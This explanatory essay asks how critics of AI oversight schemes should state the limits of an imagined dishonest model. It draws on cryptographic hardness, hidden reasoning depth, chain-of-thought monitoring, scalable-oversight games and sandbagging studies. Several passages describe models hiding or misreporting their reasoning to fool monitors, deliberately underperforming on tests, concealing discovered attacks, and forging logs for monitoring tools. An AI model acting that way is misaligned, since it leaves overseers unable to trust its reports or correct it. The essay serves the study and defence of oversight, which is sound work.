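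An overseer can use a key's length to estimate how long a search would take only if the model can't guess how someone made the key. A critic who claims that the model guessed this assumes little about what it knows, and the overseer can respond by using a better source of randomness.

### Which assumptions deserve the most trust?

Some of the assumptions behind cryptography imply others. If a particular cipher is secure, then one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions exist, then P and NP are different. Neither implication holds in reverse. A critic who says that one cipher is weak therefore claims very little compared with one who says that P equals NP, which would rule out every one-way function and every ordinary cipher.

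A polynomial-time method for SAT, the general form of the puzzle with switches, would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch finds this a more convincing reason to believe that P and NP differ than the years of failed attempts to prove otherwise. He contrasts SAT with 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It is conjectured that no method for 3SUM takes far fewer than n^2 steps, or a trillion for a list of a million numbers. Only about 15 to 20 other problems are known to have much faster methods if and only if 3SUM does, so a much faster method for 3SUM would be much less surprising than a polynomial-time method for SAT.

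The table ranks the main assumptions from best to worst supported as of early December 2026. The order in the middle is a judgement, since nobody has proved any of them.

| Assumption | Main reason to believe it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| P and NP are different | One fast method would solve thousands of unrelated problems | Nobody has a proof |
| One-way functions exist | Many different candidates would all have to fail | It requires more than P ≠ NP |
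| The post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA are secure | The NSA recommends them, and there is no known practical attack | AI significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that uses related mathematics |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys and P-384 are secure | The NSA still accepts them as a temporary measure | A large quantum computer would break both |
| 3SUM needs about n^2 steps | People have looked for a faster method and failed | The same kind of evidence supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
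| 256-bit elliptic curves are secure | There is no published practical attack | AI companies may have found an unpublished one |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis | None: it is false | AI refuted it in October 2026 |

An overseer can't build a secure cipher from P ≠ NP alone, even though it is the best-supported assumption. P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases of a problem are hard, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The overseer therefore has to rely on a more specific assumption, which is more likely to be false.

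Combining two assumptions reduces the risk of failure. In the hybrid method that the NSA approved, an attacker must break both the elliptic curve and the post-quantum scheme to read a message. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The true risk would be higher if a single discovery could break both.

A critic who insists that P equals NP still has to give a running time. An algorithm that took n^100 steps would be polynomial, but when n is 128 it would take 2^700 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every 128-bit key.

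### When the overseer learns the algorithm too

The critic usually assumes that only the model has the better algorithm. But anyone can use a published algorithm, and a general one would also make an overseer much stronger. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether any 100-bit input makes a program delete its log. A computer can check a proposed input by running the program, so this is a problem in NP, and a practical method for SAT would find such an input or show that none exists. The hardness assumptions that stop a model from forging signatures also allow some backdoors to escape a detector with limited computing power. If the critic drops those assumptions for everyone, the overseer can no longer rely on signatures but gains a way to find those backdoors.

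A new algorithm doesn't always help the overseer as much as it helps an attacker. To search for bad outcomes, the overseer needs a program that can recognise them, and nobody can write one for every harm that a person would recognise. Some algorithms are mainly useful to an attacker. If someone publishes a fast way to break the cryptographic curve P-256, the overseer learns to stop using it but gains no new way to check the model.

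Other discoveries narrow the capability gap. In October OpenAI's AI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, instead of the n^3 of the school method. In the earlier example of the phone and the supercomputer, the matrices have 10,000 rows, so the work would fall from a trillion steps to about a billion if the hidden constants were small. The phone would then come closer to doing the whole job itself, but the constants may well be enormous for a method this new.

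An algorithm gives the model a lasting advantage only if the overseer doesn't know about it. The December findings became public because AI companies disclosed them. A dishonest model that found an attack while reasoning might not report it, and its overseer would then keep trusting signatures the model could forge. Public contests offer limited protection. ecdlp.live calls its P-256 challenge a "production canary" because a winning entry would warn everyone that the curve had been broken, but anyone who wanted to exploit the attack could choose not to enter.

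Disclosing an attack also doesn't protect an overseer immediately, because the attack can still help a model until the overseer has replaced the broken algorithm. Even after the overseer changes ciphers, a model that learned of the attack could read encrypted messages it had copied earlier. Valsorda warns that signatures are harder to replace than encryption, because a system stays vulnerable as long as it accepts any old key that an attacker could forge. If one forgotten monitoring tool still accepted P-256 signatures, a model could send it forged logs. Hurst notes that some military and intelligence equipment has to run for decades, and wants engineers to design systems that can change algorithms without an outage.

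## How far ahead of their overseers are real models?

A secret attack is more useful to a model whose overseers are already far behind it. The size of that gap depends on the resource. Developers know a model's training compute because they pay for it. They must measure separately how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, how well it judges research and how likely it is to fool a weaker checker, and the results differ widely.

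### Steps that a model doesn't write down

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer below. Researchers call one trip through the stack a forward pass.

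Within a pass, results only move up the stack, so a model with 100 layers gets 100 rounds of work before it has to output a token. To work further on a finished result, it must write the result down for the next pass to read. This is why models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working that people jot down during a hard maths problem.

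Overseers can read the chain of thought, but not the reasoning between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long that hidden reasoning can be. They redraw the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and find the longest path that doesn't pass through readable text. The number of operations on that path is the opaque serial depth. In their small example, a network takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and outputs one number:

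1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. This takes two steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds them in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step).
3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in pairs, which takes three steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network carries out 47 operations, but most of them run in parallel.

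Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the work in each layer but raises the depth only to 9,000. Doubling the number of layers instead raises the depth to 17,200. A critic who gives a model four times as much compute therefore can't assume it takes four times as many steps in a row.

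Google's largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues put its depth at no more than 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the smallest. Sheffield and colleagues say that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

This limit rules out some kinds of cheating. Suppose faking a signal means scrambling a number a million times in a row, and each scramble takes at least 100 sequential steps. A model with a depth of 10,000 can do at most 100 scrambles in a pass, so it needs at least 10,000 passes and has to write a token after each one. This bound holds only if there is no shortcut, which is a hardness assumption like those behind ciphers. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that some problems with polynomial-time solutions, such as planning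 a series of actions whose results are uncertain, need long chains of steps.

A critic who assumes an unbounded model discards this limit, which real models can't avoid. Instead of reasoning, an unbounded model could store the right answer to every possible input in a table and look up each answer in very few steps. A table covering every input of just 300 binary digits would need about 10^90 entries, far more than any computer could store. Sheffield and colleagues exclude such tables by allowing a circuit at most 10^26 operations.

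### Designs that raise the limit

Developers can also raise the limit by changing the architecture. A looped transformer sends its results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Other designs feed the model's internal state back into the first layer in place of a written token, so the model can reason at length in a form that people can't read. Both approaches multiply the depth of one pass by the number of repetitions. The table shows the effect on a model whose single pass has a depth of 10,000.

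| Design | Longest chain of unwritten steps |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 10,000 |
| The same layers, looped four times | 40,000 |
| 1,000 internal steps in place of written ones | 10 million |
| Saved memories in a form people can't read | No fixed limit |

The last row matters for agents that keep notes between sessions. Notes in ordinary text don't add to the depth, and neither do text messages between agents. But if a model saves its internal state, a later session can continue the same hidden chain.

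In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Hashim, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to such concerns by saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Open models have deepened so slowly that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth.

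Overseers can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from those of earlier OpenAI models, for reasons that are still unclear. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out two possible explanations, only the second of which involves greater depth. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it may need to write less to recover from them. Alternatively, if Astra is a looped transformer, as some people suspect, the loops may let it do more computation on each token without writing anything.

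The measured depth also depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes from one round to the next, and at 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand and developers haven't since changed how the model uses it. This definition lets developers calculate the depth before training starts. But a chain of thought that gradually turns into gibberish during training would still count as readable, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that overseers can follow the reasoning.

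### Doing more with the same number of steps

Models can get better at unwritten reasoning even if their depth stays the same. Adding ten numbers one after another takes nine steps, but adding them in pairs takes only four, because the additions within each step happen at the same time. A model that learns the second method can solve longer sums in the same number of layers. A model that has memorised an answer may need hardly any steps.

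Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps rises as the perplexity of its base model falls. The base model is the network after it has learned to predict text in pretraining but before any further training. Perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. If it always gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to reduce perplexity because better prediction makes a model more useful, so ordinary progress in pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning.

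Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows, which is a different problem. Wang and colleagues admit that neither ability is a perfect proxy for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they still conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

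draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post asks every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki accepts that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

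Given these results, a critic can realistically assume that better pretraining will let the next model reason more without writing out its steps. The critic doesn't have to assume that the model has more layers.

Reading a model's chain of thought isn't always enough to oversee it, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. In an experiment in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), models needed written reasoning to diagnose difficult medical cases. The patient's sex strongly affected the models' answers, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, finds that models are becoming harder to oversee (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

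### Can models judge AI research as well as people can?

A model doesn't need hidden reasoning to mislead someone who knows less about the subject. By late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, described models as becoming competitive with human experts. AI research is the most relevant skill for AI safety, because overseers have to judge work on the systems that come next.

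Models did worse than people on one test of this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, chance could shift the model's score by about ten percentage points in either direction.

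*TASTE* uses human preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Its results are still useful to a builder who wants an AI to help review safety schemes, because a model that matches human experts in other fields may be an unreliable adviser on which safety research is worth doing.

### How often does a weaker overseer win?

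A test of research judgement doesn't measure how well a model can deceive someone who is trying to catch it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied this with four games between models of different strengths: a debate, a war game, a game involving backdoors in computer code, and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the killers among them.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a rating for general ability and a separate one for its role in each game. While a model is too weak to play at all, improvements in general ability don't change its game rating. The game rating then rises linearly with general ability, until the model plays so well that further improvements stop helping.

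The slope of that line can matter as much as the current gap. If 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a deceiver's rating but only 50 to an overseer's, the overseer falls further behind each time both sides switch to a better model.

Engels and colleagues then analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated these success rates:

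| Game | Success rate of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the models being overseen are stronger.

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. A single overseer facing a gap of 400 points wins 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the rules favoured neither side, a single overseer would win 9% of the time, and two steps would both succeed only 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore helps only in games that already favour the overseer.

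At the same gap in general ability, oversight was almost four times as likely to succeed in debate as in Mafia, so the choice of method can make a large difference. But debate still failed almost half the time, and in real use a dishonest model could need only one failure. The players were models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how success falls as the gap grows than of how today's overseers perform.

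### Which model can the overseer trust?

Most overseers now use AI. A model might write 100,000 words of reasoning for one task. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to read that, so developers have other models read it first. The most important gap may therefore be between the newest model and the best older model that people trust, rather than an unaided person.

Outsiders may face a larger gap than developers do. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had models far more powerful than any they had released. For example, Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An outside auditor with access only to public models would have to check a model stronger than any they could use.

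If each generation of models adds 150 rating points in an oversight game that favours neither side, an overseer whose best model is one generation behind would win about 30% of the time, and one two generations behind would win about 15%. Developers can avoid the larger gap by using their own unreleased models as checkers, but only if they trust them. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy monitors. Developers who decide not to rely on such a model have to use an older one, which widens the gap.

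The sources didn't say how large the gap is in any particular resource. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction about future models, since according to the article no internal model yet far surpasses people in nearly every field. But the article suggests that a critic who relies on tests of public models may underestimate what a developer's own overseers already face.

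### When a model underperforms on purpose

A builder who wants to limit the critic's imagined model needs to know what a model can't do, but tests are much better at showing what it can do. A model that solves a problem has the ability to solve it, but when a model fails, the failure may be deliberate, which researchers call sandbagging.

This could make a safeguard look much better than it is. If a model hid half of a 400-point gap, developers would expect their overseer to win about 24% of games whose rules favour neither side, when it would actually win about 9%.

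Some measurements are harder for a model to distort than others. Developers can calculate depth from the architecture before the model exists, so the model can't influence the result. Perplexity is probably harder to fake than a test score, because pretraining rewards every improvement in prediction. But a model's score on *TASTE* depends on how hard it tries. Claude Fable 5 may have scored 60% because it is a poor judge of safety research or because it was holding back. The results contain no evidence of holding back, but the score alone can't rule it out.

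Developers can try to draw out a hidden ability by training the model further on the task. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to tell them apart from ordinary models. The second team couldn't do this reliably, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance.

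The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A builder who only wants to know how capable a model is can use the higher score either way.

This method is limited where the gap is widest, because nobody can supply a correct demonstration of a task that is beyond every person and every trusted model. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success, but the model has to succeed sometimes for training to have anything to reward. If a model deliberately succeeded only once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of including a success. Also, people trained the models in the auditing game to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might hide its abilities more thoroughly.

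Even a model that is trying its best can seem weaker than it is if the test allows too little computation per answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 48% on *TASTE* at its lowest effort setting and reached 60% only at its highest.

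## How should a critic state the limits of the model it imagines?

Tests with a small token budget underestimate models most on long tasks, because those tasks use up the budget first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", one of its simulated cyberattacks. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A builder who had tested models with a smaller budget might have told a critic that no model could complete it. To avoid such mistakes, the builder and the critic both have to say how much of each resource the imagined model has.

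### Four ways to set a limit

Setting no limit is the simplest choice, but it makes good schemes hard to tell from bad ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss how to protect image classifiers from pictures altered to fool them. They point out that an attacker without constraints could change the classifier's weights, or alter a picture so much that it shows something else, and every defence fails against such an attacker.

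Cryptographers usually limit the attacker to polynomial time. They design a family of schemes, one for each value of a size parameter n, such as the length of a key. In the typical definition, which *The Foundational Cryptography Framework* (2014) also uses, the schemes must withstand every attacker whose running time is polynomial in n. This avoids counting exact steps, but developers use a scheme at one particular size, where the definition can ignore a feasible attack. For example, it ignores an attack that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps because that number grows exponentially, yet the attack takes only 1,024 steps when n is 10,000. The limit also allows polynomial attacks that need more computing power than anyone has.

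The proofs themselves often contain more exact information. *Composable and Finite Computational Security of Quantum Message Transmission* (2019) points out that cryptographers actually prove a statement about one size at a time, by showing how anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some hard problem. Designers can put their own numbers into that statement, an approach known as concrete security. *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) explains that they fix the attacker's maximum resources and the highest acceptable chance of success, then look for the smallest size that meets both limits.

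A third option is to give the imagined model the same budget as the real one. This follows from the ELK game's demand for competitive schemes, because any dishonest reporter that training produces has to fit within the scheme's budget. Christiano and colleagues would like the scheme's computation to grow more slowly than that of ordinary training, which would make the budget even tighter for larger models.

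The critic also has to say whether the model can search with its whole training budget or only with its budget per answer. If training takes 10^26 operations and an answer takes 10^16, training allows ten billion times as much searching. A model could therefore learn a lie in training that it couldn't find while answering. The builder might reply by changing the checks after training, so that the lie no longer passes.

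Finally, the critic can limit the model to a stated multiple of the overseer's resources, such as a thousand times as much compute. This limit still holds if both sides double their compute, and nobody has to know exactly how much either side has. But an hour of human judgement can't be converted into a number of operations, so the critic should state the human time separately.

| Limit | Objections a critic can raise | Objections it rules out | When it goes out of date |
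|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any lie that would pass, if computation is enough to find it | Those that need information the model lacks, such as the result of a secret random draw | Never |
| Polynomial time | Any attack whose steps grow as a fixed power of the size, however high the power | Exponential attacks, including those that are quick at the size in use | When someone finds a polynomial method for a problem that seemed to need exponential time |
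| The real model's budget | Lies that the model could learn in training or work out while answering | Lies that take more computation than that | When developers train a larger model or let it work longer on each answer |
| A multiple of the overseer's resources | Lies that exploit a gap of up to that size | Lies that need a wider gap | When the model's resources grow faster than the overseer's |

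A critic can combine these limits. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit honest debaters to polynomial time but don't limit how much time a dishonest debater can use.

The real model's computing budget probably goes out of date fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024.

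### A worked round

Suppose a scheme trusts a model's account of an incident if the account fits the records. Each account settles m yes-or-no details, such as whether a door was open at noon. It must also satisfy m conditions, each linking several details, and a program can check a condition almost instantly. Suppose also that exactly one false account satisfies every condition, and the critic says the model will find it.

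In this illustration, the model does 10^12 operations per token and writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, for a total of 10^16 operations. The per-token figure is probably of the right order of magnitude. A commenter under *my picture of the present in ai* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos uses 0.8 to 1.2 trillion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations.

How many conditions the model can defeat depends mostly on its algorithm:

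| Steps the model needs | Most conditions it can defeat | With twice the budget | Conditions needed to make lying take 10^30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^m (trying every account) | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| 2^(m/log₂ m) | About 470 | About 480 | About 1,000 |
| m^3 | About 215,000 | About 271,000 | 10 billion |
| Any finite number (unbounded model) | Any number | Any number | No number is enough |

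If the critic's model tries every account, the builder can fairly reply by adding conditions. With 100 conditions, the search would take more than 10^14 times the model's computing budget. Even if that budget grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take about 35 years to cover the search.

The builder should leave some margin, because a model that can't finish the search might still find the false account by chance. With 60 conditions, that chance is about 0.9%. A builder who wants to keep it below one in a million needs 74 conditions.

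Adding conditions also works against the second algorithm, but the builder needs about ten times as many. The increase hardly matters if a program checks them, but if a person spent five minutes on each, the work would grow from about eight hours to more than 80. The builder may also ask whether the algorithm helps at practical problem sizes, since the new subexponential methods for 3-SAT don't.

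An algorithm that takes m^3 steps changes the builder's options, because doubling the number of conditions doubles the overseer's work but multiplies the model's by only eight. Such an algorithm is realistic when each condition requires only that an odd number, or an even number, of certain details be true. The conditions then form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in about m^3 steps by eliminating one unknown at a time. The builder should instead use conditions for which nobody knows a fast general method, such as "at least one of these three details is true", and should state that the scheme then relies on a hardness assumption.

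Adding more conditions will never stop a model with unlimited computing power. The builder could instead show that only the true account fits the records, or add secret random checks against the truth. Otherwise, the builder has to state the limit that the scheme relies on, and the critic can then argue that real models will exceed it.

The builder can rule out every shortcut when the results being searched are random. Chiesa and colleagues describe a table with 2^m rows, one for each possible molecule, and m columns, one for each laboratory test. Anyone can check whether a given molecule passes by reading the m results in its row. If each result is as random as a coin flip, no algorithm can find a molecule that passes every test without asking for results. With 53 tests and a limit of a million results, even a model with unlimited computing power has at most about a one in nine billion chance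 of finding one. The laboratory can enforce the limit by counting the model's requests. But real test results depend on chemistry, so a model that understood the chemistry could predict many of them without asking.

### What an objection must state

The builder's reply in each of these cases depends on details that "a powerful enough model would find a lie" leaves out. A useful objection states:

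1. which resource the model uses
2. how much of that resource the failure takes
3. how this amount grows as the model or the scheme gets larger
4. whether the failure remains when the model has less of the resource.

The choice of which resources to count can change which of two schemes looks stronger. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) compares the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM-768 with AES-192, an ordinary cipher with a 192-bit key. If only the attacker's time counts, the best known attack on ML-KEM-768 takes about 2^186 steps, which makes it slightly weaker than AES-192, at 2^192. But that attack needs an enormous amount of memory. If memory counts as much as time, the figure for ML-KEM-768 rises to 2^318, while AES-192 stays at 2^192. The ranking reverses once memory is given 4.5% of the weight of time.

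The US standards agency NIST has considered several resources separately. Its message *Update on category 1 security* concerns attacks that seem to need too few operations for a scheme to meet NIST's lowest security level. NIST was open to arguments that such an attack might not count against the scheme if it needed more than 2^75 sequential steps, 2^100 bits of memory, or 2^120 bits of reading and writing.

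A critic should also give a reason for the amount of computing power it assumes. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* gives reasons for its limits on how many steps an attacker with a quantum computer could take in sequence. It suggests 2^40 for a year on the quantum computers then envisaged, 2^64 for a decade on ordinary computers, and at most 2^96 for a thousand years on a machine built from single atoms with signals travelling at the speed of light. Anyone who disagrees with a limit can then dispute the physics or the length of time used to set it.

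To answer the third question, the critic has to say what happens when developers build a larger model. In the worked round, doubling the budget lets a model that tries every account defeat one more condition, which the builder can easily add, but it lets a model with the m^3 algorithm defeat about 56,000 more. Progress in algorithms matters too. Gupta and Rana found that the estimated computation needed for one kind of attack on schemes like ML-KEM drifted by 9.79 bits a year over eight years. Each bit is a factor of two, so the estimate changed by a factor of almost 900 a year, far faster than chips improve.

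A critic can cut the model's computing budget to see how much an objection depends on it. Suppose the scheme has 50 conditions and the model gets a thousandth of its original budget. It can now try every account only for schemes with up to 43 conditions, so an objection that relies on doing this fails. The builder still has to answer an objection that uses the m^3 algorithm, which needs only 125,000 steps for 50 conditions.

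### Two objections from the ELK game

One of the breaker's first ideas in the ELK game, a reporter that makes perfect inferences from human knowledge, fails the test. The breaker identifies the resource this reporter needs, computation per answer, but gives no reason to think that a real model could have enough of it. With less computation, the reporter's inferences would no longer be perfect, so the breaker had to replace it with a more limited one.

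The breaker's later objection, about a reporter that removes suspicious patterns from its answers, passes:

- **Resource:** it uses computation per answer.
- **Amount:** a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N steps, where N is the size of the human model.
- **Growth:** this amount doesn't increase with the size of the predictor, whereas the work of answering honestly may.
- **Less of it:** the reporter needs only the direction of people's errors. If people put a chance at 2% and the intermediate model puts it at 50%, ten runs would usually reveal it.

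An objection that passes can still be wrong. This one would be wrong if the intermediate model missed the errors that matter, but researchers could investigate that specific claim.

### Could an AI critic choose a convenient budget?

An AI critic could meet all four requirements and still choose a budget that suits its argument. For a scheme with 60 conditions, trying every account takes about 10^18 operations, so the critic might give the model 10^19. If the builder added five conditions, the critic could raise the budget again.

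The builder can prevent this by stating the limit when proposing the scheme. Carlini and colleagues treat the assumptions about an attacker as part of a defence, and say that anyone who claims to have broken the defence must stay within them. An attack that breaks those assumptions may still be worth publishing, since it can show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't disprove the defender's claim.

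This gives the builder the same temptation to choose a convenient number. In an earlier guide, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) objected to researchers testing their defences against attacks of only 10 or 100 steps. No realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. To avoid arbitrary choices, Gupta and Rana accept only ways of counting the computing resources an attack needs that someone has already defended in a publication, a standards document or an estimation tool. For an alignment scheme, the builder could start from the compute that developers actually use and add a margin for the next few years.

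The two sides don't have to agree on a compute budget if the critic reports the smallest one that makes the scheme fail. For 60 conditions, this is about 10^18 operations if the model has to try every account. A developer whose model writes 10,000 tokens per answer therefore has some protection, but one who allows 30 million tokens, as AISI did, gives the model 3 × 10^19 operations and shouldn't rely on the scheme. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend graphing how often attacks on image classifiers succeed as the attacker gets more freedom to change the picture, and extending the graph until they always succeed.

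A critic could still exaggerate how good the model's algorithm is, but the builder can ask to see it run on small cases. Going from 20 conditions to 40 multiplies the work by about a million for a model that tries every account, but by only seven or eight for either of the faster algorithms. Going from 200 to 400 distinguishes the two faster algorithms, because it multiplies the work by about a million for the first and eight for the second. An ordinary research computer could run all of these tests.

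If the critic has no algorithm to run, it can only suggest that one might exist. The builder should then list among the scheme's assumptions that no model has a fast method for these conditions.
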